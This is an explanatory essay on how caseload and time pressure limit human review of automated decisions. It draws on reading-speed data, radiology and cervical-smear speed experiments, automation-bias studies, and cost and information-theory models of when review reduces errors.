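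Reading speed is the best-measured part. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found an average of 238 words a minute for silent reading of English non-fiction. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute. At the average speed, a reviewer would need about 150 seconds to read a 600-word file. They would read 79 words in 20 seconds and about five in the 1.2 seconds in Cigna's records.

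Checking may be slower than ordinary reading. Brysbaert describes old tests in which students had to spot a word that didn't fit in a short paragraph. They read easy paragraphs at about 309 words a minute. With harder paragraphs, the average was 212 words a minute on one test and between 130 and 154 on another. At the slowest of these speeds, 600 words would take more than four and a half minutes.

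Suppose opening the file takes five seconds, comparing takes five and deciding takes one. These three numbers are only illustrative, but they show how much the floor depends on where the evidence is:

| Where the evidence is | Words to read | Time floor |
|---|---|---|
| In a box the reviewer knows to check | 10 | 14 seconds |
| Halfway through a 600-word letter | 300 | 87 seconds |
| At the end of the letter | 600 | 162 seconds |

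The minimum time needed to review a document varies with the document and the task. In 1.2 seconds, a reviewer couldn't finish opening the file. Twenty seconds may be enough for a moderator to judge a short post, but not for a caseworker to find a problem halfway through a letter. A reviewer who has to look up a 100-word rule needs another 25 seconds.

### Can experts skim?

Experienced reviewers could object that they don't need to read every word, because they know where errors tend to be and recognise a bad case on sight. The diffusion model partly supports this. Boag and colleagues note that drift increases as people learn a task, quickly at first and then more slowly. A judge with twice the drift could halve her boundary from 1 to 0.5 and still decide 88% of cases correctly, in a quarter of the time.

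There is a limit to how fast people can skim, however. The reading researcher Carver estimated 450 words a minute for skimming and 650 for scanning for particular words. A 600-word file would then take 80 seconds to skim or 55 to scan. Brysbaert doubts that people have separate speeds like these, except for reading and scanning. He also cites a review that concluded nobody can read more than 1,000 words a minute without a severe loss of understanding. At that speed, the file would take 36 seconds.

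Scanning works best when the reviewer knows exactly what she is looking for, such as a date or a missing signature. It is less suited to errors she can find only by connecting two passages, such as a stated income that doesn't match the payslips. Research on speeded-up speech suggests a similar distinction. In a study Brysbaert describes, people could still answer questions about series of numbers and letters played at nearly twice the original speed, but their understanding of a formal lecture fell with any increase in speed.

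Pattern recognition also depends on practice with feedback. A moderator who has seen a thousand copies of the same scam can probably recognise the next one almost immediately. But a reviewer who never learns which of her approvals were wrong may get faster without getting more accurate. Fast expert review is therefore most plausible for short, standard cases where all the evidence is on one screen and reviewers regularly learn of their mistakes.

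## What do experiments show when trained inspectors and AI-assisted reviewers are hurried?

When five radiologists read CT scans at twice their usual speed, they made major misses in 27% of cases, up from 10%. Radiologists should be better than most reviewers at working fast, because they have years of practice and all their evidence is on a screen. People who screen cervical smears also find fewer abnormalities when they speed up. When reviewers get AI advice, the effect of hurry depends partly on whether they see the advice before or after forming their own view.

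### Reading scans at double speed

Evgeniya Sokolovskaya, a doctor at Monmouth Medical Center in New Jersey, and her colleagues published the CT experiment in 2015. They sorted 53 scans of the abdomen and pelvis into four levels of difficulty. They timed each radiologist's normal work, then gave each one 12 scans to report at that speed and 12 of similar difficulty to report twice as fast.

The radiologists made 6 major misses in 60 cases at normal speed and 16 in 60 at double speed. Four of the five did worse when hurried. A difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.03), but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 30 percentage points. In *Increasing Speed Of Radiology Interpretations Increases Interpretation Errors* (2015), an interview about the study, Sokolovskaya called for a larger trial at several hospitals, with cases closer to a normal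 day's workload.

Haste doesn't increase every kind of error. In an earlier experiment by Edwards and colleagues, fourteen radiologists reported on 90 images in three batches, each at a different speed, and raised fewer false alarms when hurried. People in a hurry may report fewer findings, both correct and incorrect, so a hospital that counted only false alarms could conclude that rushing had improved the work.

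The experiments also don't show that naturally fast radiologists are careless. Sokolovskaya's team compared each radiologist's hurried work with her own work at her usual speed, so a colleague who always reads twice as fast may be just as accurate. Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?* describes a critique by two radiologists, Muroff and Berlin, who object to generalising from studies with so few readers and scans.

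### A legal limit on smears per day

In a Pap test, or cervical smear, a laboratory puts cells from the cervix on a glass slide. A cytotechnologist, a specialist in examining cells, looks for abnormal ones that could become cancer. A few abnormal cells are easy to miss because most slides are normal and a slide can hold tens of thousands of cells.

American law limits how fast cytotechnologists can work. In November 1987 the Wall Street Journal exposed cut-price "Pap mills" that gave screeners an incentive to rush. Some laboratories paid by the slide or set quotas of more than 200 a day (Paxton, 2010, *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*). Legislation in 1988 led to a limit of 100 slides per working day of eight hours or more, an average of at least 4.8 minutes per slide. Someone who screens for four hours may examine at most 50.

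The number 100 did not come from an experiment, and Ann Moriarty, a pathologist whom Paxton interviewed, said that the original numbers had no scientific backing. Under the rule, reproduced by OMB.report, the maximum "must not be employed as an individual's performance target", and laboratories must also set a personal limit for each screener and reassess it every six months. But one inspector estimated that 95 to 99% of screeners had the legal maximum as their personal limit. He said he had never seen a laboratory notice for itself that someone had gone over the limit.

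Some states are stricter. California allows 80 smears a day, or six minutes per slide. In August 2026, New York's Wadsworth Center (2026) proposed the same limit in revisions to its laboratory standards.

### What happened when software picked the fields

In 2003 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the ThinPrep Imaging System, which scans each slide and picks out 22 small areas, or "fields of view", for the screener to check. If she sees nothing abnormal in them, she can report the slide as negative. Otherwise she has to examine the whole slide. The FDA set the limit for this system at 200 slides a day, or 2.4 minutes each.

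The evidence for 200 slides a day was weak. The approval trial reported that one screener averaged 230 slides a day, but that figure was extrapolated to an eight-hour day. The screener actually worked 4.5 hours and screened about 129 slides a day. The trial's highest figure, 320 slides, was extrapolated from a screener's best hourly rate, without accounting for breaks or fatigue. No one in the trial had screened that many slides in a day.

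Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2010), in *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day*, tested faster screening directly. Three cytotechnologists at a laboratory in Indianapolis used the imaging system to screen 9,667 smears over eight weeks. They began at their usual speed, then worked as fast as they felt was safe, and finally tried to work about 15% faster than that. Colleagues outside the experiment rescreened every slide.

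| Weeks | Instruction | Slides per day | Minutes per slide | Slides reported as abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Usual speed | 88 | 5.0 | 10.4% |
| 4 to 6 | As fast as feels safe | 103 | 4.3 | 9.2% |
| 7 and 8 | About 15% faster again | 118 | 3.7 | 8.6% |

The percentages in the last column come from adding up the three screeners' individual results. The paper's summary gives 8.3% for the last phase, which doesn't match its count of 300 abnormal slides out of 3,107 (9.7%). If 300 is the right count, the fall in detection is small enough to be due to chance. But the individual results are consistent with one another, so 8.6% is probably correct.

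Rescreening supports the conclusion that the screeners missed more. The share of abnormal slides they had wrongly passed rose from 3.8% to 7.0%, based on only 11 misses in the first phase and 21 in the last. The true numbers were probably higher, since Elsheikh and colleagues cite an estimate that rescreening catches only 30% of misses. The detection rate for the most serious precancerous changes fell from 0.9% to 0.7%, but there were too few cases to rule out chance.

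The screeners described how they went faster. They stopped glancing outside the 22 fields and ignored subtle signs that would normally have made them examine a whole slide. Full examinations fell from 25% of slides to 20%. Two screeners used timers to keep pace, and all three stopped discussing difficult cases with colleagues because it took too long. They worked so fast that they sometimes couldn't remember whether they had seen yeast on the current slide or two slides earlier. Managers had told them that the higher numbers were expectations, not a quota, but the screeners treated them as a quota.

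### Seventy slides can mean a hundred

In 2011 a task force of the American Society of Cytopathology (2012) recommended that laboratories average no more than 70 slides per screener per day, with at most seven hours of screening. The ASCT, a society of cytotechnologists, supported both limits in its *Workload Recommendation On Automated Pap Test Screening* (2012).

The 70 is less strict than it sounds because of how regulators count slides. Under a method that the FDA clarified in 2010, a slide counts as half if the screener looks only at the chosen fields, and as one and a half if she also examines the whole slide. Elsheikh (2015) gives the example of someone who fully examines 20 of 100 slides:

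$$80 \times 0.5 + 20 \times 1.5 = 70$$

She has therefore looked at 100 slides, with 4.2 minutes for each in a seven-hour day.

By the same method, the 118 slides a day in the last phase of the Indianapolis experiment count as about 83. That is well within the federal limit of 100, even though the screeners missed more at that speed. Their usual 88 slides count as about 66, just below the recommended 70.

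This way of counting also rewards less thorough work, because a screener who never examines a whole slide can review 200 a day within the federal limit. The task force therefore also recommended that screeners fully examine at least 15% of slides or twice the percentage found to be abnormal, whichever is higher.

Working faster can cancel the accuracy gained from automation. A review that Elsheikh describes compared studies of the imaging system and found that the system helped screeners detect more of the serious abnormalities when they examined 60 to 103 slides a day. Above 103 slides a day, they detected no more than they would have without it.

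Newer software narrows the search further. Hologic's Genius system uses AI to choose individual cells and shows them in a gallery of five rows, with six main images in each and six more available. Reviewers must look through the whole gallery, according to the FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System*. In a 2025 comparison, *Impact of the Genius Digital Diagnostics System on workflow and accuracy*, reviewers took 70 seconds per slide with Genius and 138 with the older imaging system. They agreed with the final diagnosis about equally often with either system.

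So less time per slide doesn't have to make screening worse if software does more of the searching. In the manufacturer's trial, reported in Hologic's *Genius Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius Cervical AI Algorithm* (2024), teams caught 81.5% of high-grade or more serious cases with the AI and 74.0% with a microscope alone. They also wrongly flagged more of the other slides with the AI, 5.2% compared with 2.8%. The benefit varied between laboratories. The catch rate for low-grade or more serious abnormalities rose by 17 percentage points at one site and fell by seven at another.

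About 15% of the readings in that trial were of high-grade or more serious cases. In the Indianapolis laboratory, screeners working at their usual speed reported high-grade changes on only 0.9% of slides. People tend to miss more when the target is rare, so catch rates in daily work could be lower than in the trial.

### Why people miss rare targets

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated this low-prevalence effect in 2005. Volunteers looked at cluttered pictures of everyday objects and said whether each one contained a tool. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one picture in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

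The volunteers could look for as long as they liked, but they gave up sooner when tools were rare. After dozens of pictures without a tool, a quick "no" is nearly always right. A reviewer can therefore hurry even without a quota or a timer. The effect resembles the result of the experiment with moving dots, in which students leaned towards the more common answer.

Professionals also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital's breast screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%. Cytologists and newly trained airport baggage screeners showed the same effect in related experiments.

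People who check automated decisions may catch a smaller share of errors as the machine improves and errors become rarer. A reviewer who catches 93% of errors in a training set where half the outputs are wrong might catch far fewer in a queue where one in a hundred is wrong. Her catch rate on the training set would then overstate the share of errors she catches in her daily work.

### Puzzles with a timer

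In the experiments described so far, people searched on their own or looked where software pointed. Many reviewers instead receive a proposed answer. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) tests how hurry affects people's use of these answers.

Participants recruited online played doctors treating sick aliens. Each puzzle listed an alien's symptoms and a set of rules, and the player chose one of several medicines. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. A second-best medicine earned half a point, so the AI alone would score 70%.

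In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes each. Some saw a 60-second timer for each puzzle, which changed colour as time ran out, but they could keep working after it reached zero. Some saw the AI's recommendation straight away, and others saw it only after giving their own answer, which they could then change. Each of these two groups had about 46 people with the timer and about 46 without it.

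| | Time per puzzle, without and with timer | Score | Poor advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 86 → 44 seconds | 66% → 51% | |
| AI advice first | 76 → 41 seconds | 77% → 74% | 41% → 59% |
| AI advice after own answer | 79 → 55 seconds | 79% → 76% | 36% → 44% |

"Poor advice" here includes both wrong and second-best recommendations. The timer clearly made people follow more poor advice when they saw the advice before answering, but the increase was smaller and could be due to chance when they answered first.

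Despite this, AI advice made hurried people much more accurate. With a timer, people who saw the advice first scored 74%, compared with 51% for those without it. An organisation choosing between these two options would be right to provide the AI.

With the timer, people followed poor advice more often, but the overall score reflected little of this increase. Since 40% of recommendations were poor, an 18-percentage-point rise in the share of them that people followed means about seven more poor recommendations accepted per 100 puzzles. The score fell by only three points, partly because a second-best medicine still earned half a point. People scored seven points higher than the AI working alone when there was no timer and four points higher when there was one, though that difference could be due to chance.

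An earlier experiment with 159 people found a weaker effect. Each person alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a timer. When the advice came first, people followed 51% of the poor advice without the timer and 56% with it, a difference that isn't statistically significant. People kept working quickly after the timer disappeared, which made the two conditions harder to compare, so Swaroop and colleagues then gave each person only one condition. This carryover also suggests that a reviewer who learns to work fast during a busy month may not slow down afterwards.

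People also differed consistently in how much they relied on the AI. Those who followed more poor advice in the first half of the session tended to do the same in the second half. On hard puzzles with a timer, these people scored 55% when they saw the advice first and 70% when they had to answer before seeing it.

### Pathologists with ten seconds

The alien puzzles were new to everyone, so they can't show whether expertise protects people. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) describes a comparable experiment with 28 pathology experts, most of whom had more than 15 years' experience.

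The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Laboratories need this estimate because some genetic tests work only on samples with enough tumour cells. At least two weeks later, the experts judged the same images again with an AI's estimate beside each one. In both rounds, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The AI was a real detection program, very accurate on about half the images and often wrong on the rest.

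An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the level that one common genetic test requires. In 38 of 560 judgements with AI (7%), an expert who had been right without AI switched to a wrong answer that matched the AI's. These cases were evenly split, with 19 under the countdown and 19 without it.

With 280 judgements in each condition, the experiment could not reliably detect a change of about four percentage points in the true rate under time pressure, so this result doesn't establish that hurry has no effect. The experts did give the AI's estimate more weight with the countdown, according to *Stuck on Suggestions*, a longer analysis of the same experiment. Their average rose from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means copying it.

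The researchers also concluded that time pressure made these errors more severe. When experts switched to a wrong answer, they were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 points without it. But each average covers only 19 judgements, which varied a lot, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The 7% and the puzzle experiment's 59% measure different things, so the lower figure is not necessarily reassuring. Swaroop's team divided by the number of times the AI gave poor advice. Rosbach's team divided by all judgements, including those where the AI was right and those where the expert had been wrong from the start. If the AI was on the wrong side of the 25% threshold for a quarter of the images, and experts working alone got 80% of those right, they would have had 112 chances to be misled. The 38 judgements behind the 7% would be about a third of those.

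But some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the AI. Pathologists often disagree about tumour percentages, and an expert whose estimate is close to 25% could land on the other side of that figure two weeks later just through inconsistency. A group that judged the images twice without AI would have shown how often this happens.

The AI reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points with unlimited time, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with the countdown. The gain was less clear at the 25% threshold, where the AI corrected 29 wrong answers but made 38 right ones wrong.

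Experience helped somewhat. If the model's trend holds across the whole range of experience, experts with more than 15 years in the field gave the AI about 0.18 less weight than those with under five. Only two participants had under five years, so that comparison is shaky.

### Why hurry sometimes makes people ignore advice

Some earlier experiments found the opposite effect. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of emergency clinicians, describes research in which people with more time were more likely to abandon their first answer and accept the AI's. Swaroop's team cites similar findings by Cao and colleagues, in which people usually relied less on advice when they had less time to revise their first answer.

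Whether people see the AI's answer before or after giving their own probably explains much of this conflict. Changing your mind takes time, so people in a hurry tend to stay with the first answer they had, which is their own if they have already answered and often the AI's if the screen shows it from the start. The pathologists fit this pattern too, because their own estimates were at least two weeks old when they saw the AI's estimate beside the image.

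In the puzzle experiment, people who answered before seeing the advice also followed somewhat more poor advice with a timer. But the timer had hurried their first answers too, so they may have had less reason to trust them.

In a further analysis of the 28 experts, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) found that experts relied more on AI estimates that were close to their own earlier wrong ones. Under the countdown, experts relied more on the AI overall, but this closeness mattered less. One possible reason is that hurried experts had less time to compare the AI's estimate with their own impression, so they relied on it whether or not the two agreed.

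People who spend longer on a decision don't always rely less on AI advice. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants who believed that more depended on their decisions deliberated longer, yet tended to follow wrong AI advice more often. Participants had no time limit, so the extra time may have reflected self-doubt, which would give them a reason to defer to the AI.

### From short experiments to daily queues

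In most of these experiments, hurried people saved time by dropping checks that seldom change the answer. The smear screeners examined fewer slides in full, and the puzzle solvers worked through fewer of the rules once they had a recommendation. Skipping a check usually does no harm in any one case, so people get little warning that their work is getting worse.

The size of the effect in a real queue is much less certain. Rosbach's team points out that pathologists normally feel pressure from the number of samples waiting, while a countdown applies equally to every image. The countdown may exaggerate the harm, because the experts couldn't save time on easy images to spend on hard ones. They were also unpaid volunteers without the patient's history, and may have taken less care than they would at work.

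Other differences suggest that the problem is worse in real queues. The AI gave poor advice on 40% of the alien puzzles, so players were often reminded to check it. If only 5% of outputs are wrong, the low-prevalence effect makes reviewers even more likely to stop looking. The puzzles also took only 20 minutes, which is too short to show what happens after weeks of fast work.

In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to look for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrate on borderline marks. The workshops didn't measure how many errors either approach caught.

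The Indianapolis smear experiment is the most realistic of these speed tests because the screeners worked full days on real patients' slides. It had only three participants, and all of them went through the speed increases in the same order, so tiredness or a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the drop in detection. But fatigue is also part of working fast day after day. Over five weeks at the higher speeds, the screeners needed frequent rests, became unfriendly to their colleagues and said they couldn't work like that routinely.

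## At what caseload does review stop adding information?

As a reviewer's caseload grows, she eventually introduces more errors than she corrects. At a still higher caseload, her verdicts no longer depend on whether the machine was right. We can calculate both caseloads from her speed-accuracy curve and the machine's error rate, and they can be far apart.

### When review makes decisions worse

Let $p$ be the machine error rate, $h$ the catch rate and $f$ the false overturn rate. A decision is wrong after review if the reviewer missed an error or overturned a correct output:

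$$\text{error rate after review} = p(1-h) + (1-p)f$$

This assumes a yes-or-no decision, so overturning a wrong output always puts it right. Review reduces errors only if the result is below $p$, which means:

$$\frac{h}{f} > \frac{1-p}{p}$$

If the software is wrong 5% of the time, correct outputs outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so the catch rate has to be more than 19 times the false overturn rate for review to reduce errors. The reviewer in the hypothetical audit caught 60% of errors and wrongly overturned 2% of correct outputs, a ratio of 30. If she wrongly overturned 5%, the ratio would be 12, and her review would raise the error rate from 5% to 6.75% even though she still caught most of the software's errors.

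For yes-or-no decisions, the condition means that more than half of her overturns must be right, so an agency can test it by auditing only the overturned cases. In this example, she overturns about 78 of every 1,000 outputs and is right about only 30 of them. When a decision has more than two possible answers, an override can also replace one wrong answer with another. For this reason, *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026), which is about correcting the answers of AI models, counts "rescues" and "regressions" separately.

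As the machine improves, it gets harder for a reviewer to correct more errors than she introduces. With a 1% error rate, her catch rate must be more than 99 times the rate at which she wrongly overturns correct outputs. If she catches 60% of errors, she can wrongly overturn at most about 0.6% of correct outputs. Her catch rate may also fall, since people miss a larger share of rare targets.

*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) proves that review raises accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the machine on the cases she sees. The paper tests this with a model that predicts when the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon. Review was predicted to break even at a reviewer accuracy of 93.05%, and in trials with simulated reviewers the break-even point fell between 90% and 95%. The reviewer with the 6.75% error rate is right 93.25%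 of the time, so her review lowers the accuracy of a machine that is right 95% of the time. She could still help with a group of cases on which the machine is right only 70% of the time, if she finds them no harder than the rest.

### Judges who override an algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies bail decisions in a large American city, where software estimates the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again, then recommends release or detention. The paper compares each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved while releasing the same share of defendants. Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released, but the paper could estimate this because cases reached judges more or less at random.

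On average, the judges' overrides increased missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of judges did worse than it and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

The overturn rate wouldn't have identified the better judges, because they overrode the algorithm about as often as the others and for similar-looking defendants. They weren't more experienced either. They seem to have differed in how they used facts the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Giving reviewers more time per file therefore probably won't help those who use it to consider the wrong facts.

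According to *Better Together?* (2025), workers in a child protection field experiment effectively combined an algorithm's predictions with their own judgement. Their role gave them an advantage over the algorithm, and they knew which data it used.

### Verdicts that still carry information

A reviewer whose overturns make decisions worse may still know something useful. Mutual information measures how much her verdict tells us, on average, about whether the machine was wrong. Benish (2020), in *A Review of the Application of Information Theory to Clinical Diagnostic Testing*, uses it to measure what a medical test reveals about a patient's disease. In a review queue, the reviewer's verdict $v$ takes the place of the test result, and whether the machine was wrong, $w$, takes the place of the disease:

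$$I = \sum_{v,w} P(v,w)\,\log_2\frac{P(v,w)}{P(v)P(w)}$$

The result is in bits, and learning how a fair coin landed provides one bit. In terms of the reviewer's two rates, the same quantity is:

$$I = H(q) - pH(h) - (1-p)H(f)$$

Here $q = ph + (1-p)f$ is the share of outputs she overturns, and $H(x) = -x\log_2 x - (1-x)\log_2(1-x)$ measures the uncertainty about an event with probability $x$.

*Fifty years of Shannon information theory* (Casagrande, Fabris and Girometti, 2022) explains that mutual information is zero when two variables are independent. A reviewer's decisions meet this condition whenever $h = f$. Approving everything therefore provides no information, and neither does overturning every twentieth case unread. But with a 5% machine error rate, approving everything leaves the error rate at 5%, while overturning every twentieth case raises it to 9.5%.

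Ghanem proposes zero overrides as a warning sign that an operator isn't reviewing the outputs of a machine known to make errors. This would identify a reviewer who approves everything, but only over enough cases. If a machine is wrong 1% of the time, 37% of 100-output samples contain no errors, so even a careful reviewer would have nothing to override in them. The test wouldn't identify a reviewer who overturns cases at random.

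The reviewer with a 60% catch rate and a 5% false overturn rate provides about 0.07 bits per case. A perfect reviewer would provide 0.29 bits, which is $H(p)$ for a machine error rate of 5%. The chance that an output is wrong is 5% before review, and it rises to 39% if she overturns the output or falls to about 2% if she approves it.

The agency could therefore treat her overturns as flags for a second look. Suppose a senior colleague decides the 78 flagged cases in every 1,000 and gets 90% of them right. About eight of those decisions would be wrong, along with the 20 errors the first reviewer missed, for an error rate of 2.8%. The software was right in 61% of the flagged cases, so this process makes fewer errors than the software alone if the colleague is right more often than that.

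The information that review adds, measured in bits, depends on the machine error rate, so we can't use it alone to compare reviewers from different queues. It also ignores the stakes. Benish points out that the death of a patient with a 50% chance of survival carries as much information as a coin toss.

### From caseload to information

Suppose the reviewer at the benefits agency has five hours, or 18,000 seconds, for review each day, the machine's error rate is 5%, and she always overturns 2% of correct outputs. Her time per case is the 18,000 seconds divided by her caseload. Her speed-accuracy curve, which has a floor of 30 seconds, then gives her catch rate.

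| Cases per day | Time per case | Catch rate | Error rate after review | Information per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6 minutes | 82% | 2.8% | 0.16 bits |
| 200 | 90 seconds | 44% | 4.7% | 0.06 bits |
| 1,000 | 18 seconds | 2% | 6.8% | 0 |
| 5,000 | 3.6 seconds | 2% | 6.8% | 0 |

Review stops adding information at 600 cases a day, when the reviewer reaches her 30-second minimum per case. It stops reducing errors sooner, at about 220 cases a day, when she has 82 seconds for each. Between those caseloads, making her overturns final does more harm than good, but the agency could still use them as flags.

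The reviewer could narrow this gap by overturning only when she is nearly certain, but she would gain little. At 300 cases a day, if she cut her false overturn rate to 0.1%, she would catch about 3% of errors and lower the error rate from 5% to 4.95%, or about one fewer error per 2,000 cases.

A manager who counted only the errors this reviewer catches would miss this decline and think her work had improved, because more errors reach her as her caseload grows. At 50 cases a day, she catches about two of the 2.5 errors that reach her. At 5,000 cases a day, she has 3.6 seconds per case and overturns about five of 250 errors by luck, so her count is higher even though she catches a much smaller share.

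The table assumes that she divides her time equally. With 1,000 cases, she could instead approve 850 unread and spend two minutes on each of the other 150. She would catch between four and five errors and create about three, so the error rate would be 4.8% rather than 6.8%. Some verdicts therefore still have value at a high caseload, but the agency would need to know which cases she had read.

### Why no single caseload fits every task

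This reviewer's limit of 600 cases comes from an invented floor of 30 seconds. The floors estimated earlier for reading documents give very different limits for the same five hours:

| Where the evidence is | Time floor | Caseload at which information stops |
|---|---|---|
| In a box the reviewer knows to check | 14 seconds | About 1,290 |
| Halfway through a 600-word letter | 87 seconds | About 210 |
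| At the end of the letter | 162 seconds | About 110 |

At 200 cases a day, she could be reviewing the box adequately and learning almost nothing from the letters.

The machine's error rate affects whether the reviewer's overturns reduce errors, but not the caseload at which her review stops providing information, which stays at 600 cases a day. If the machine were wrong 20% of the time, she would improve decisions up to about 400 cases a day instead of 220. If it were wrong 1% of the time, she would make decisions worse at any caseload unless she overturned less than 2% of correct outputs.

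### Counting the cost of each mistake

So far, a missed error has counted the same as a wrongly overturned output. If $C_m$ is the cost of a missed error, $C_f$ the cost of a wrong overturn and $C_r$ the cost of the reviewer's time per case, review is worthwhile when:

$$p\,h\,C_m - (1-p)\,f\,C_f > C_r$$

Suppose a missed error costs $200, a wrong overturn $20 and a review $2. For every 1,000 cases, the reviewer with the 6.75% error rate catches 30 errors, which prevents $6,000 of harm. Her wrong overturns cost $950 and her time costs $2,000, so the agency is $3,050 better off than without review, even though it makes more mistakes. If a missed error cost $20 and a wrong overturn $200, the agency would lose $10,900 by having her review the cases.

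Differences in the cost of errors can also justify reviewing one kind of output more than another. In their river example, Yu and colleagues assume that missing a dangerously warm day costs 100 times as much as a review, and a false alarm three times as much. With a perfect reviewer, a "safe" prediction is worth reviewing if its chance of error exceeds 1%, but a "too warm" prediction only if its chance of error exceeds 33%. These costs are illustrative, but an agency could similarly set different thresholds for proposed refusals and approvals.

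*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a version for software that reads individual fields in financial documents. Review pays only if the software's chance of being right is below:

$$1 - r - \frac{c}{L}$$

If reviewing a field in a document costs $2 and leaves a 3% chance of error, a field where an error costs $200 is worth reviewing when the software is less than 96% likely to be right. If an error costs $40, the threshold is 92%. A single confidence threshold for the whole document would therefore waste reviewers' time on some fields or miss costly errors in others.

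### How much checking is worthwhile?

Lijo's *Counting the Bandages* uses costs to work out how long a reviewer should spend on each draft. It assumes that the chance of finding an error within $V$ minutes is:

$$s(V) = 1 - e^{-V/\kappa}$$

The constant $\kappa$ is the average time it takes to find an error when one exists. If $\kappa$ is five minutes, a reviewer finds 63% of errors in five minutes and 86% in ten. This curve has no time floor, unlike the one for the benefits reviewer.

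If a missed error costs $c$ minutes later on and fixing one during review takes $R$ minutes, checking is worthwhile only when the machine error rate is above:

$$p^\dagger = \frac{\kappa}{c-R}$$

With $\kappa = 5$, $R = 10$ and $c = 600$, this threshold, $p^\dagger$, is about 0.85%. Above it, the best checking time is $\kappa \ln(p/p^\dagger)$. For a machine that is wrong 5% of the time, that is 8.9 minutes per draft, so a reviewer with five hours could check about 34 drafts, not counting time for repairs.

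In this model, as long as checking is worthwhile, a reviewer who knows the machine's error rate lets errors through at the same rate, $p^\dagger$, however often the machine is wrong. A better machine therefore saves her time but doesn't make the finished work more accurate until its error rate falls below $p^\dagger$. An organisation would need to audit 352 drafts and find no errors to show with 95% confidence that the machine's error rate is below 0.85%.

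The reviewer has to know the machine's error rate to choose the right amount of checking. Lijo tested what happens when the reviewer's estimate is wrong, again using a language model as the reviewer. The model checked one-page briefs with nine financial figures each. It was told to count each look-up in a company's accounts as three minutes lost and a missed error as ten hours lost. With those values, checking every line is worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contain an error.

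When Lijo told the model the true error rate, it checked nothing in three-quarters of reviews if the rate was 2%, and checked every line of every brief if the rate was 10% or more. He then gave it 40 briefs with a true error rate of 30% but told it the rate was 3%. The model looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 reviews, and 9 of the 40 briefs went out with a wrong figure. When it was told the true rate, it looked something up in every review and no wrong figures got through.

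The false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but added 135 minutes later. The model was no worse at recognising errors; whenever it looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the figure. Warning it not to trust the stated rate barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews with the warning, the model called the rate unverified and then checked nothing.

This reviewer was following its instructions, since 3% is below the 4.5% at which full checking is worthwhile. The experiment is not direct evidence of how people would respond, but it shows how a review can lose most of its value even with no time limit. An organisation could cause the same problem by giving reviewers an optimistic figure for the machine's accuracy.

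The closest human parallel that Lijo discusses is an experiment with management consultants on a task that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants with GPT-4 and some training in using it took 26 minutes on average and were right 60% of the time, compared with 38 minutes and 84.5% for those without it. Using GPT-4 saved time overall only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to fix. The consultants may have trusted the model too much, but they may also have checked little because the experiment gave them little reason to care.

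### What can review do without information?

A review that provides no information about errors might still deter people from submitting bad cases. Deterrence only works on people and organizations, such as applicants who might forge a payslip or a company that supplies the software, not on the software itself.

Deterrence doesn't always depend on the chance of being caught. For *Tax Audits as Scarecrows* (2017), Bérgolo, Ceni and colleagues worked with Uruguay's tax authority to send letters to 20,440 small and medium-sized firms. Adding statistics about audits and penalties to a standard letter raised tax payments by about 6.3%. Firms didn't pay more if their letter gave a higher audit probability, and a later survey found that the statistics had lowered firms' estimates of their chance of being audited. The researchers think fear explains these results better than a calculation of risk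 does.

But the Uruguayan audits were real, so the experiment can't show that audits would keep deterring people once they learned that nobody read their files. Stronger evidence on deterrence comes from audits that examined cases. Shi (2023), in *Monitoring for Waste*, found that every dollar Medicare spent auditing hospital admissions saved $24 to $29. About 90% of the savings came from admissions that hospitals no longer made, although auditors examined at most 4% of admissions. Patients whom hospitals stopped admitting were no more likely to return within 30 days, which suggests that the audits mainly deterred unnecessary stays.

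Review can also make a named person responsible for a decision. This gives an applicant someone to complain about, but it doesn't give the reviewer more control. Naito cites Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they don't meaningfully control.

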